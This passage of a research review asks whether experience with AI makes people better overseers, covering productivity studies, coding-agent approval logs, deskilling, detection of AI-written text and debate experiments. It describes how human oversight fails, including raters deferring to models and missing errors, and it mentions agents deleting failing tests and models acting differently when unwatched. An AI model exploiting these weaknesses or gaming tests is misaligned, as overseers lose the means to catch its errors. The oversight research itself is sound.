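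METR (2026) thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI condition. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too. Some people ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

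If the returning developers did save 18%, their old belief in a 20% saving would now be about right without any improvement in their self-assessment. METR didn't publish a comparable figure for developers' beliefs in the second experiment, so it isn't known whether the gap between belief and reality has closed.

One of the reluctant developers compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. People who never work unaided lose the comparison they would need to judge what AI adds. Researchers lose it too when everyone in a study has AI, as in the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which randomly assigned only the model each person used. People with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight. That difference measures progress between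 models, but it doesn't show how much either group contributed to the result themselves.

In early 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more valuable AI had made their work. The typical answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. People who used AI more, and those who had used it for longer, reported larger gains. Using AI more may increase the gains, people who gain more may choose to use it more, or people may overestimate their gains more as they use it. METR did not measure the workers' output, so it could not compare their answers with it. It looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could find public work by two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

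METR's own staff reported the smallest gains. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about the earlier trial and lowered their estimates towards the truth, but they may also have overcorrected or had work less suited to AI. If METR's preferred explanation is right, knowing how people misjudge AI helps with self-assessment, but someone could know a great deal about how language models work without knowing this.

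### A saving of seven seconds

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mistake on tasks that take a minute or two, which leave less room to lose track of time than several hours of messy software work. Its three preregistered studies had 2,691 participants in total. The tasks included adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake and writing a short thank-you message.

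In the main comparison, some people predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them either alone or with a chatbot (GPT-4o).

| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Measured time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

The measured time saving is too small to distinguish from zero, and on the easier version of each task AI made people about 10 seconds slower. Participants predicted their time working alone fairly accurately, and nearly all the error was in their predictions of their time with AI. They spent much of that time, about 49 seconds, on the prompt, even though 41% of prompts were just the instructions copied and pasted.

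The figures compare group averages, so they don't show how wrong any one person was. The AI group also had to use the chatbot at least once per task, including on sums that some of them would have done in their heads. In another of the studies, people could choose whether to use AI, and they used it on 47% of tasks. A separate group asked about the same tasks said they would prefer AI on 33%.

The last study tested whether experience corrects the mistake. Yu and colleagues had 592 people start by doing two tasks with AI, doing two tasks alone, or filling in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, against 27.7% for those who had started alone. People who had started alone chose AI no less often than those who had filled in the questionnaire, so the difference came from having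 used AI.

People who had started with AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although participants on the whole still agreed. Yu and colleagues see a risk of a feedback loop, in which use strengthens a false belief and the belief encourages more use. The experiment only partly supports this. Use led to more use a few minutes later, but that could be inertia. The question about speed came after the free choice, so people who had just used AI may have been justifying themselves. People who began with AI also had not yet found out how fast they were without it, and the lack of the same comparison may have misled METR's developers.

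Neither team measured checking, but a mistaken belief about time saved could affect it. A developer who thinks an agent has saved her half a day may accept more of its work than she can review.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Records of how people use a coding agent come closer to measuring how they check its work. The main evidence is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzes logs from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can switch to automatic approval and can interrupt the agent while it is working. Anthropic defines a turn as the period from when the agent starts working until it stops, and half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds.

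| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions' experience) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

One reading is that people check less as they get used to the agent. Experienced users are twice as likely to let every action through without approving each one, and they interrupt fewer than one turn in ten. The Decoder, a technology news site, took the figures to mean that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". This would be the kind of complacency Bainbridge described in control rooms.

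In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users check differently. Someone who approves every step seldom needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to watch it and step in when something goes wrong. Users can also approve a step without checking it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying attention to what they are approving. If new users click through the prompts without reading them, turning the prompts off removes very little checking.

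The logs don't show what share of an agent's mistakes users catch, because they don't record how many mistakes it made. Suppose an agent makes 5 serious mistakes in 100 turns with a new user, and she interrupts at all 5. A year later, she interrupts 9 times in 100 turns, each time at a serious mistake. If the agent made 9 serious mistakes in those turns, she is still catching them all, but if she now gives it harder jobs and it made 18, she is missing half. The log would show a 9% interruption rate either way. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks.

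Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons, users had interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone.

Individual users may not have changed. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who used the agent that often may have trusted it from the start. Default settings also matter, as Anthropic notes, because everyone starts with manual approval and some people may just take a while to change it.

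The logs also don't record what happens after the agent stops, which is when the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues did most of their checking. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records from 718 firms and found that after firms adopted coding agents, code reviews took longer, more changes needed revision and reviewers left more comments. These findings are hard to reconcile with a general collapse in checking. Reviewers may have become more careful, or they may only have been reacting to worse code. To tell these apart, researchers would need to seed errors in the work of both new and experienced users. They would also have to ask how confident each user was, because neither the logs nor the firms' records show what people thought of their own checking.

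### Unaided work after ten minutes of help

Repeated use could also harm an overseer's judgement more slowly, by weakening the skill she uses for checking. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) looked for early signs of this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Participants solved a series of fraction or reading problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given the chatbot each problem, along with the solutions to the fraction problems, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Each session lasted about a quarter of an hour.

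| Last three problems | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI at any point | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in the first experiment is partly an artefact of who was excluded. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying. The exclusions removed 43 people from the unaided group and only 6 from the AI group, leaving more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on an unaided pretest. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points, which is probably the better estimate for fractions, and the difference in skipping was no longer distinguishable from chance.

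Skipped problems count as unsolved, so people who didn't try could account for up to about half of the gap in each experiment. They had little reason to try, because their pay didn't depend on their answers. A reviewer whose name is on a release has more at stake. But persistence is still part of checking, because a reviewer often has to run several tests that reveal nothing before finding a hidden defect.

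The unaided group had just worked through a dozen or so similar fraction problems and seen the correct answer after each mistake. Much of the difference may therefore be practice that the AI group missed, since people did not forget how to do fractions in ten minutes. Missed practice is a more obvious worry for a trainee programmer than for someone with twenty years' experience.

How people used the chatbot seems to have mattered more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the unaided group. People chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may have wanted to finish quickly. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, which makes it less likely that a difference in skill explains the result.

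Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after they used AI, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or builds up with repeated use. Exposure outside the experiment can be much greater, and in a later study of Claude Code, Anthropic reported that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Liu and colleagues describe most earlier evidence on deskilling as correlational or based on small samples, but they cite an experiment by Bastani and others in which high-school students who had practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to tutor the students reduced the harm.

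A broad review found little more evidence of harm. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) collected 584 empirical papers, but only 21 were about AI, and those relied heavily on self-reports. The reviewers call the erosion of higher-order thinking by AI "hypothesized". Their searches ended in August 2025 and so miss recent experiments, but they were looking specifically for harm and had no reason to pass over evidence of it.

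### From lost practice to missed errors

These findings suggest that heavy use could indirectly make someone a worse judge of her own oversight. She lets AI do the work, gets less practice and loses some of her skill. She then misses errors she would once have caught, but feels as sure of her reviews as before.

Experiments support only the first step of this argument, the loss of skill, and only over 15 minutes of work on fractions and reading. The claims that the loss grows over months and that it affects established skills such as programming are inferences. The planted-bug and assertion experiments give only mixed support for the claim that lower skill leads to missed errors, and neither followed people whose skill was fading.

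Becker and colleagues also point out that fading skill would make AI look more useful. In the earlier example, a job took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. If the developer gets out of practice and would now need 150 minutes alone, but still needs 119 with AI, the tool saves her about 21%. Her belief that AI saves her a fifth of her time would then be correct, but only because her own skill had declined.

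The least certain part is whether confidence would stay high as skill declined. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of, which would damage their calibration. But they didn't measure confidence, and their results could also mean that people who skipped problems had become less sure of themselves. An overseer who has lost both skill and confidence would at least know to ask for help.

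Heavy users of coding agents may also get better at reviewing code. Someone who reads an agent's code all day might learn to spot its typical mistakes, even as she gets slower at writing code herself. But without feedback on the bugs she misses, more practice could make her faster at reviewing without making her much more accurate.

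## Frequent chatbot users who recognise AI-written text

Heavy chatbot use seems to make some people better at judging whether an AI wrote a text. Most people are bad at this. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether self-descriptions were AI-written and were right 50% to 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) describes five frequent users whose majority vote was wrong about only one of 300 articles, half of which were AI-written.

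### How the researchers found the five

The human articles were non-fiction pieces from eight American publications, such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*. For each one, Russell and colleagues had a model write a counterpart from the same title and subtitle. They hired annotators through Upwork, a freelancing site, to read the articles in batches of 60. The annotators labelled each article as human or AI, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their verdict in a paragraph, but never learned which verdicts were wrong.

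Five people with varied backgrounds read the first batch, in which GPT-4o had written the AI articles. Four of them judged correctly about 52% of the time. The fifth, who edited AI-written text every day, judged 58 of the 60 articles correctly.

The researchers then looked for more people like the fifth by recruiting ten native English speakers who had a background in editing or writing, used language models often and had edited the models' output. Five of the ten got at least four right in a trial of five articles that most of the original group had misjudged. Four of those five then scored at least 54 out of 60 on the full batch and joined the original high scorer as "experts".

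The paper's title is too general. Of the ten people recruited because they fitted its description, only four met the standard. Some of the others may also be good at the task, since five of them were tested on only five unusually hard articles. The experts' scores on the first batch are weak evidence, because four of the five had to do well on it to be included. The later batches are a fair test, and the five did about as well on the next two, so they hadn't just been lucky.

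Neither frequent use nor skill with words seems to have been enough on its own. One of the four people who scored near chance used chatbots daily but worked in finance. The other three worked with text, one of them as a copywriter and author, but had used chatbots a few times at most. Four people are too few to establish much, but their results are consistent with the skill coming from reading AI prose as closely as an editor does. Talent probably matters too, since Russell and colleagues note that some people were already very good at detecting machine-written text in studies from before ChatGPT.

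### "Testament", "crucial" and Emily

The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25% and originality in 24%. They knew that the models of the time overused "testament" and "crucial" and often listed things in threes. One expert also noticed recurring names. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

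The non-experts also looked at wording and grammar, but with the wrong expectations. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI and expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than machines, when people make more.

Russell and colleagues made some of the later batches harder. In the third, GPT-4o paraphrased the AI articles sentence by sentence. For the fifth, the researchers paid the experts for lists of the clues they used and compiled them into a guidebook. They then told OpenAI's o1-pro to write "humanised" articles that a reader using the guidebook would not recognise as AI-written.

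| Source of the AI articles | Average accuracy of the five | Accuracy of Annotator 3 | Mistakes by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 90% | 0 of 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92% | 100% | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 97% | 0 of 60 |
| o1-pro | 88% | 58% | 1 of 60 |
| o1-pro, humanised | 83% | 48% | 0 of 60 |

The vote was much more accurate than the individual voters, who made 140 mistakes in 1,500 verdicts. They relied on different clues, so they seldom made the same mistake. If their mistakes had been completely unrelated, we would expect the vote to have been wrong once or twice in 300 articles, which is about what happened.

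A single reader would be less reliable, especially where AI text is rare. On average, each expert caught 87% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human ones. If 50 of 1,000 articles were by AI, such a reader would catch about 43 of them and wrongly flag about 53 human articles. A teacher with the same skill would need to know this before acting on a suspicion.

### When the model changed

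On the first batch, the non-experts' accuracy was close to chance, while the experts were right 95% of the time. Yet the non-experts' average confidence was 4.03 out of 5, nearly as high as the experts' 4.39. The non-experts were clearly far too confident, though these ratings don't measure exactly how much they overestimated their accuracy.

The experts' confidence fell as the task got harder, as it should have. It averaged 4.38 and 4.48 on the second and third batches and 4.21 on the o1-pro articles. On the humanised batch, 15% of their confidence ratings were the lowest possible.

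Annotator 3 is the most interesting of the five for the question of oversight. This annotator, a copy editor who used AI daily, got all 60 articles right in the Claude batch, but then recognised only 5 of o1-pro's 30 articles and none of the 30 humanised ones. They had come to treat contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as marks of a human writer, and o1-pro used them. They had shown real skill on 180 articles but lost most of it when the model changed, and without feedback they had no way to find out. The averages above pool everyone's ratings, so they can't show whether Annotator 3 had any doubts.

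Annotator 2 had a milder version of the same problem. They relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude. In the Claude batch, they missed 6 AI articles and flagged 9 human ones as AI. Three other annotators who were also new to Claude had little trouble.

### Frequent use without the skill

Studies that didn't select people for their performance have found much less benefit from using AI. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech speakers saw 17 pairs of short passages, each with one passage by a human and one by GPT-4o, and chose which the human had written. Their accuracy had no detectable relation to how often they used language models.

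This doesn't contradict the result for editors. The passages were only about 100 words long, and the researchers asked how often people used AI but not what they used it for, so someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day would count as a frequent user. But it suggests that even frequent ordinary use doesn't teach people to recognise AI prose.

Milička and colleagues randomly chose some participants to see the right answer after every pair of passages. Those participants were right 65% of the time, compared with 55% for the rest. Average confidence was about the same in both groups. Without feedback, people did worse the more confident they were, and they were right less than half the time when they gave the highest confidence rating. This was partly because people usually found the AI passage easier to read and assumed that the more readable passage was the human one. With feedback,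 people were no longer least accurate when most confident, and their most confident verdicts were mostly right. But the overall link between confidence and accuracy in that group was still too weak to distinguish from zero, so the result doesn't show that they were well calibrated.

Subject expertise hasn't protected people from false confidence either. In *Do teachers spot AI?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), neither 89 novice teachers nor 200 experienced ones could tell ChatGPT's essays from students'. Both groups were overconfident, though there were some signs that the experienced teachers judged better. Waltzer and colleagues (2023) found that high-school teachers picked out the ChatGPT essay in 70% of pairs, but their confidence didn't predict their accuracy. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), peer reviewers in human–computer interaction, who probably know more about AI than most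 teachers, were not significantly better than chance at judging who had written research abstracts.

Russell and colleagues' experts read articles from models that are now about two years old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with frequent users and current models. Some of the same researchers have since tested models as detectors. In 2025, GPT-4o caught at most 78% of the AI articles, even with the experts' guidebook in its prompt. In *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts with a simple prompt and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. AI prose evidently still has a recognisable style, though people may no longer be able to spot all the signs that a model can detect.

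### Style and mistakes

An overseer usually needs to judge whether work is correct, which is a different task from recognising its author. Stylistic signs recur throughout a text, so a reader who misses one will soon see another, but a mistake may occur only once, in a sentence that reads like those around it. The silent defects that programmers missed in an agent's code were mistakes of this kind, and finding them took some programming skill.

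The experts in Russell and colleagues' study rarely needed to check facts, and only 7% of their explanations mentioned factual accuracy. The one AI-written article that they collectively judged to be human-written was about the search for a ninth planet and quoted real astronomers by name. The model had been given little more than a title and subtitle, so it almost certainly invented the quotations. A frequent chatbot user might suspect this, but she would have to look up the quotations to be sure, and she would need to know some astronomy to find a mistake in the science.

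People can also be better at judging whether a text is true than at recognising that an AI wrote it. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) tested both on the same texts. Participants recognised true AI-written texts as AI-written 45% of the time and as true 66% of the time.

### Where intuition can be trusted

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein disagreed for years about expert intuition. Kahneman studied its errors, while Klein studied people such as fire commanders, whose intuition is often excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Experienced nurses can sense a dangerous infection in a newborn before the blood test shows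 it, because there are early signs and the nurses soon learn whether they were right. Stock pickers lack valid cues, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that predicted it.

Kahneman and Klein write that no "subjective marker" distinguishes correct intuitions from faulty ones, and that confidence often reflects the consistency of the evidence more than its quality.

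Editors who use chatbots come close to meeting both conditions. Chatbot writing has a regular style, and an editor who asks a chatbot for a draft knows the draft is AI-written, so every draft is a labelled example. The five experts may have learned this way without any training, although nobody has tested this. The daily user in finance would have had labelled examples too, but perhaps no reason to pay attention to the wording.

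Some oversight tasks are similar. A reviewer who has caught an agent deleting a failing test instead of fixing the code can watch for this and quickly confirm it by checking the changed files. A reader who suspects that a reference is invented can look it up in a minute. Experience with AI should help people spot such patterns, at least until a new model fails in new ways, as Annotator 3's experience suggests.

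Other tasks lack valid cues, feedback or both. A rater who compares two long answers about tax law without knowing the subject has little to go on except how they sound. Raters and red-teamers often don't find out what they missed. Someone judging whether a model would behave differently if its input suggested that nobody was watching has hardly any known cases to learn from.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein use the psychologist Robin Hogarth's term "wicked environments" for situations where this happens, and repeat his story of a doctor who correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor felt patients' tongues to make his predictions and didn't wash his hands in between, so he was infecting them himself. A rater could be in a similar position when a developer trains a model on her verdicts. If she mistakes a confident tone for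 accuracy, the model will learn to sound more confident. She will then think its answers are improving, whether or not they are right more often.

Even genuine experts are usually good at only some parts of their job, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Auditors, for example, may be skilled with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think this is one source of overconfidence, because professionals find it hard to tell where their skill ends. A frequent user who is rightly confident that she can recognise AI-written text could make the same mistake by also trusting her sense of whether it is true.

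## Human judges in scalable oversight experiments

In scalable oversight experiments, people act as overseers and usually report how confident they are. The experiments provide useful data on accuracy and confidence but very little on the judges' familiarity with AI, so they offer little evidence on whether people who know AI well are better judges of their own oversight.

### An assistant that is usually right

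*Confirmation bias* reports two studies by Recchia and colleagues. In the first, 192 people answered four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants first stated how likely they thought each one was. They then questioned a chatbot (GPT-3.5, according to the methods section) for as long as they liked and stated their probabilities again. The researchers told them that the chatbot was right most of the time, but not always. It had got three of each person's four questions right when the researchers asked it directly.

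Half the participants first read two arguments from the chatbot, one for each answer. This minimal form of debate was meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs.

Talking to the chatbot raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%. But the chatbot alone had scored 75%, so participants would have done better on average by accepting all its original answers.

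| Right answers | Chatbot originally right (576 questions) | Chatbot originally wrong (192 questions) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting every original answer | 576 | 0 | 576 (75%) |
| Participants | about 473 | 72 | about 545 (71%) |

Participants corrected 72 of the chatbot's errors but failed to back about 103 of its right answers. Only 40 of the 72 corrections clearly came from good questioning, in which people caught the chatbot contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. In another 20 cases, the chatbot had switched to the right answer and argued for it. The rest included slips and lucky guesses.

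On average, participants became more confident in the chatbot's original answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. The odds they gave that answer rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and about 2.2 when it was wrong. Someone who started at 50% would have ended at 82% for a right answer and 69% for a wrong one.

Reading both arguments made no reliable difference to overall accuracy, though in an exploratory analysis it helped people when the chatbot was wrong. However, those who read the arguments had a worse average Brier score (0.376, against 0.329 for the others). These scores seem to be on a scale twice as long as the one used earlier, since on the earlier scale someone who was right 73% of the time and always claimed certainty would score only 0.27.

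Recchia and colleagues explain that this group scored worse because the other group deferred more to the chatbot, which was right three-quarters of the time. An overseer who accepted every answer with 75% confidence would therefore be perfectly calibrated without catching any errors.

### Why deference is the comparison to beat

Many experiments on debate compare it with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Researchers usually assign the adviser the right answer half the time, so a judge who always accepts the adviser's answer scores 50%. A protocol can look useful by beating that score and still be no better than trusting a real model, which is usually right more than half the time.

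Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should also compare oversight protocols with simple deference and with "open consultancy", in which the model argues for whichever answer it prefers. In July 2025 they knew of no published experiment in which human judges had done better with a protocol than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model.

Always accepting the model's answer is a hard baseline to beat on accuracy, but it provides no oversight. If the 72 errors that participants corrected would have been serious, and the 103 right answers they failed to back only wasted some time, the participants were more useful than their overall score suggests. A company screening code for sabotage might accept that trade-off. To decide, it would need to know how accurate its reviewers were when the model was right and when it was wrong, because overall accuracy combines the two.

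### Twenty minutes of research

In the second study, participants had more time and could look things up. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions each on much the same subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants stated their initial probabilities, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and stated their probabilities again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, before giving their final probabilities. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, but participants again knew only that it was right most of the time.

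Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For example, one question about a Lojban translation was what a particular verb meant. The questions didn't improve participants' accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Experts who reviewed the questions thought only about 40% of them were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

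After doing their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This was still true of a second group, who earned $15 for each correct answer. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias. A wrong answer can contain several true statements, and people may have become more confident each time they verified one.

Another possibility is that the questions themselves were misleading, and that online research would have led people to the same wrong answers without GPT-4. The study could help test this because it included ten people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer. They were right 73% of the time. If they also became more confident in the wrong answers on the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, GPT-4's influence can't be the whole explanation.

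Those ten people's scores also varied much more than the others'. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to be sure, but seeing the answers may have pulled people's scores towards GPT-4's own, which would help weak researchers and hold back strong ones.

### What the evaluators already knew

Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. One of their two tasks used four-choice exam questions on subjects from history to law. People working alone got 57% right. The model alone got 57% when asked directly and 66% with the best prompting method. People using the model got 75%.

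Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations from this task and found that participants sent fewer messages before right answers (4.5 on average) than before wrong ones (5.6). The researchers suggest that part of the gain came from a simple strategy in which participants gave their own answer if they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

A rough calculation shows that people could get almost exactly the assisted participants' score by accepting the model's answer whenever they would otherwise have guessed, without evaluating a single argument. Suppose people know the answers to 43% of the questions and guess the rest, with a one-in-four chance each time. They would get about 57% right, as the unaided participants did. If they accepted the model's answers instead of guessing, and the model was right on 57% of those questions, they would get 43% plus about 33%, or 76%.

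The calculation is probably too generous, since questions that people can't answer are likely to be harder for the model too. Short conversations are also weak evidence that people used the strategy, because people may talk for longer about harder questions. But the calculation shows that the result doesn't require skill at spotting the model's mistakes. If the gain came from what people already knew, it will shrink as models learn those things too.

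The other task is harder to explain this way. Participants had five minutes to answer a question about a story of around 5,000 words, with help from a model that had the full text. They got 77% right, while the model alone got 67% with its best prompting method. The length of their conversations was unrelated to their accuracy. They could hardly have known the answers beforehand. Some asked the model for a quotation and then searched for it in the story, which let them check a claim without knowing more than the model.

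### Confidence with an assistant

Bowman and colleagues also recorded participants' confidence. They measured calibration error as the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, averaged over the five confidence levels participants could choose.

| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, alone | 57% | 54% | 6 points |
| Exam questions, with the model | 75% | 80% | 12 points |
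| Story questions, alone | 49% | 38% | 17 points |
| Story questions, with the model | 77% | 75% | 7 points |

Access to the model made people more confident in both tasks, but it improved calibration only on the stories. This fits the idea that people judge themselves better when they can check the model's claims against a source. But the two tasks also used different people and different time limits, and each average comes from only four people. The researchers had excluded a fifth person from each group for doing far better than the rest when working alone.

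The four participants' combined vote was overconfident in both tasks when it reached the maximum confidence of 99%. At that level, it was right on 81% of the exam questions and 88% of the story questions.

Participants saw the right answer after every question, but their average accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of several percentage points. The researchers didn't report whether calibration improved, which would have been more informative here, because seeing the answers can teach people how often they are wrong even if they learn no law.

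### Confidence after a debate

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used stories from the same collection, but the judges couldn't read them. Two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers and could show the judge short quotations. With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single human consultant argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. The judges' calibration error was also lower with debaters (11 points, against 17 with a consultant).

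When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges' accuracy did not differ detectably between debate and consultancy. Judges identified the correct answer more often when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one, probably because it was bad at deceiving them.

Judges in this experiment had unusually good conditions for learning to calibrate their confidence. They learned the right answer after each session, and a leaderboard ranked them by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had given it, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Raising one's confidence from 90% to 99% gains 0.14 points if the answer is right and loses 3.3 if it is wrong, so it raises a judge's expected score only if they are at least 96% sure. Yet when judges of human debates were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time. Below 90% confidence, they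 tended to be underconfident.

The main results don't compare early sessions with later ones, so they don't measure how much the judges learned. Practice may explain part of debate's advantage over consultancy, because participants had been judging debates for months before the first consultancies.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, compared 21 human judges of AI debates. The judges differed less in accuracy and Brier score when they judged debates than when they heard a single consultant argue for one answer. Most of the variation arose when the consultant argued for the wrong answer, because some judges were much better than others at resisting it. The choice of overseer may therefore matter more when nobody is arguing the other side. But the researchers had picked these judges for agreeing with one another and explaining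 their decisions well, so an ordinary group would probably vary more.

In more recent experiments, judges again did better with debate than with consultancy, but not by enough to make them reliable. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges' average Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate. After a consultancy it worsened from 0.266 to 0.335, and the most confident judges were markedly overconfident. On the usual scale, always answering 50% scores 0.25, so debate moved judges from slightly worse than that to slightly better.

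In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and consultant in experiments with 507 people. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate and fell slightly, from 51% to 49%, after a consultancy. Starting accuracy was low partly because the design ensured that about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic.

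People's confidence after a debate helped predict whether they were right, but it was too high. Across the debate and group-deliberation experiments, 61% of judgements after the debate were right. People reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 in 28% of judgements, and 75% of those were right. An organisation could reasonably use such ratings to choose which verdicts to recheck, but it shouldn't treat a rating of 85 as an 85% chance of being right. Each person judged only one debate, so the experiments provide no evidence about the effects of practice.

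### Help that makes people agree with the model

Google DeepMind's work on oversight starts from the possibility that humans and AI make different mistakes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes two ways to benefit from this "complementarity". One gives human raters an AI assistant, and the other combines separate ratings from humans and AI.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of using AI to help check facts in AI output. The first combined human and AI ratings based on the AI's confidence, which gave better results than relying on humans or AI alone. The second gave people an AI assistant, which made them more accurate. They relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but their trust was more appropriate when it displayed only search results and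 evidence.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, extended this to 3,957 questions on tasks such as detecting a model's lies and spotting an agent's unsafe plans. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and took the most common answer among three raters. Without help, these groups of three were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Claude Sonnet. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78% of the time.

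The researchers then tried two kinds of assistance. One showed raters three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and with a reason for each. The other used Gemini to split the question into smaller parts and fill in the high-confidence answers.

| Committee accuracy | No help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's three answers: all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Sonnet's three answers: Sonnet wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
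| Gemini's smaller parts: all questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Gemini's smaller parts: Gemini wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but raters became much less likely to be right when the model was wrong, which is when an overseer is most needed. The researchers caution that they could not show that the assistance caused the differences between conditions. On some tasks, the assistants also lacked the web search that the model had when it answered alone, so their advice could differ from the model's recorded answers.

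Raters' confidence can also lower accuracy after they give a verdict, if a system uses it to choose between their answer and the AI's. Raters who had Gemini's help were more confident, so a system that picked the more confident answer chose the human's more often. The combined answers were then 0.5 percentage points less accurate than with unaided raters, though that difference could be chance. Agreement among the three raters was not a strong guide to whether the committee's answer was right, with an AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence.

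### Practice with feedback and experience with AI

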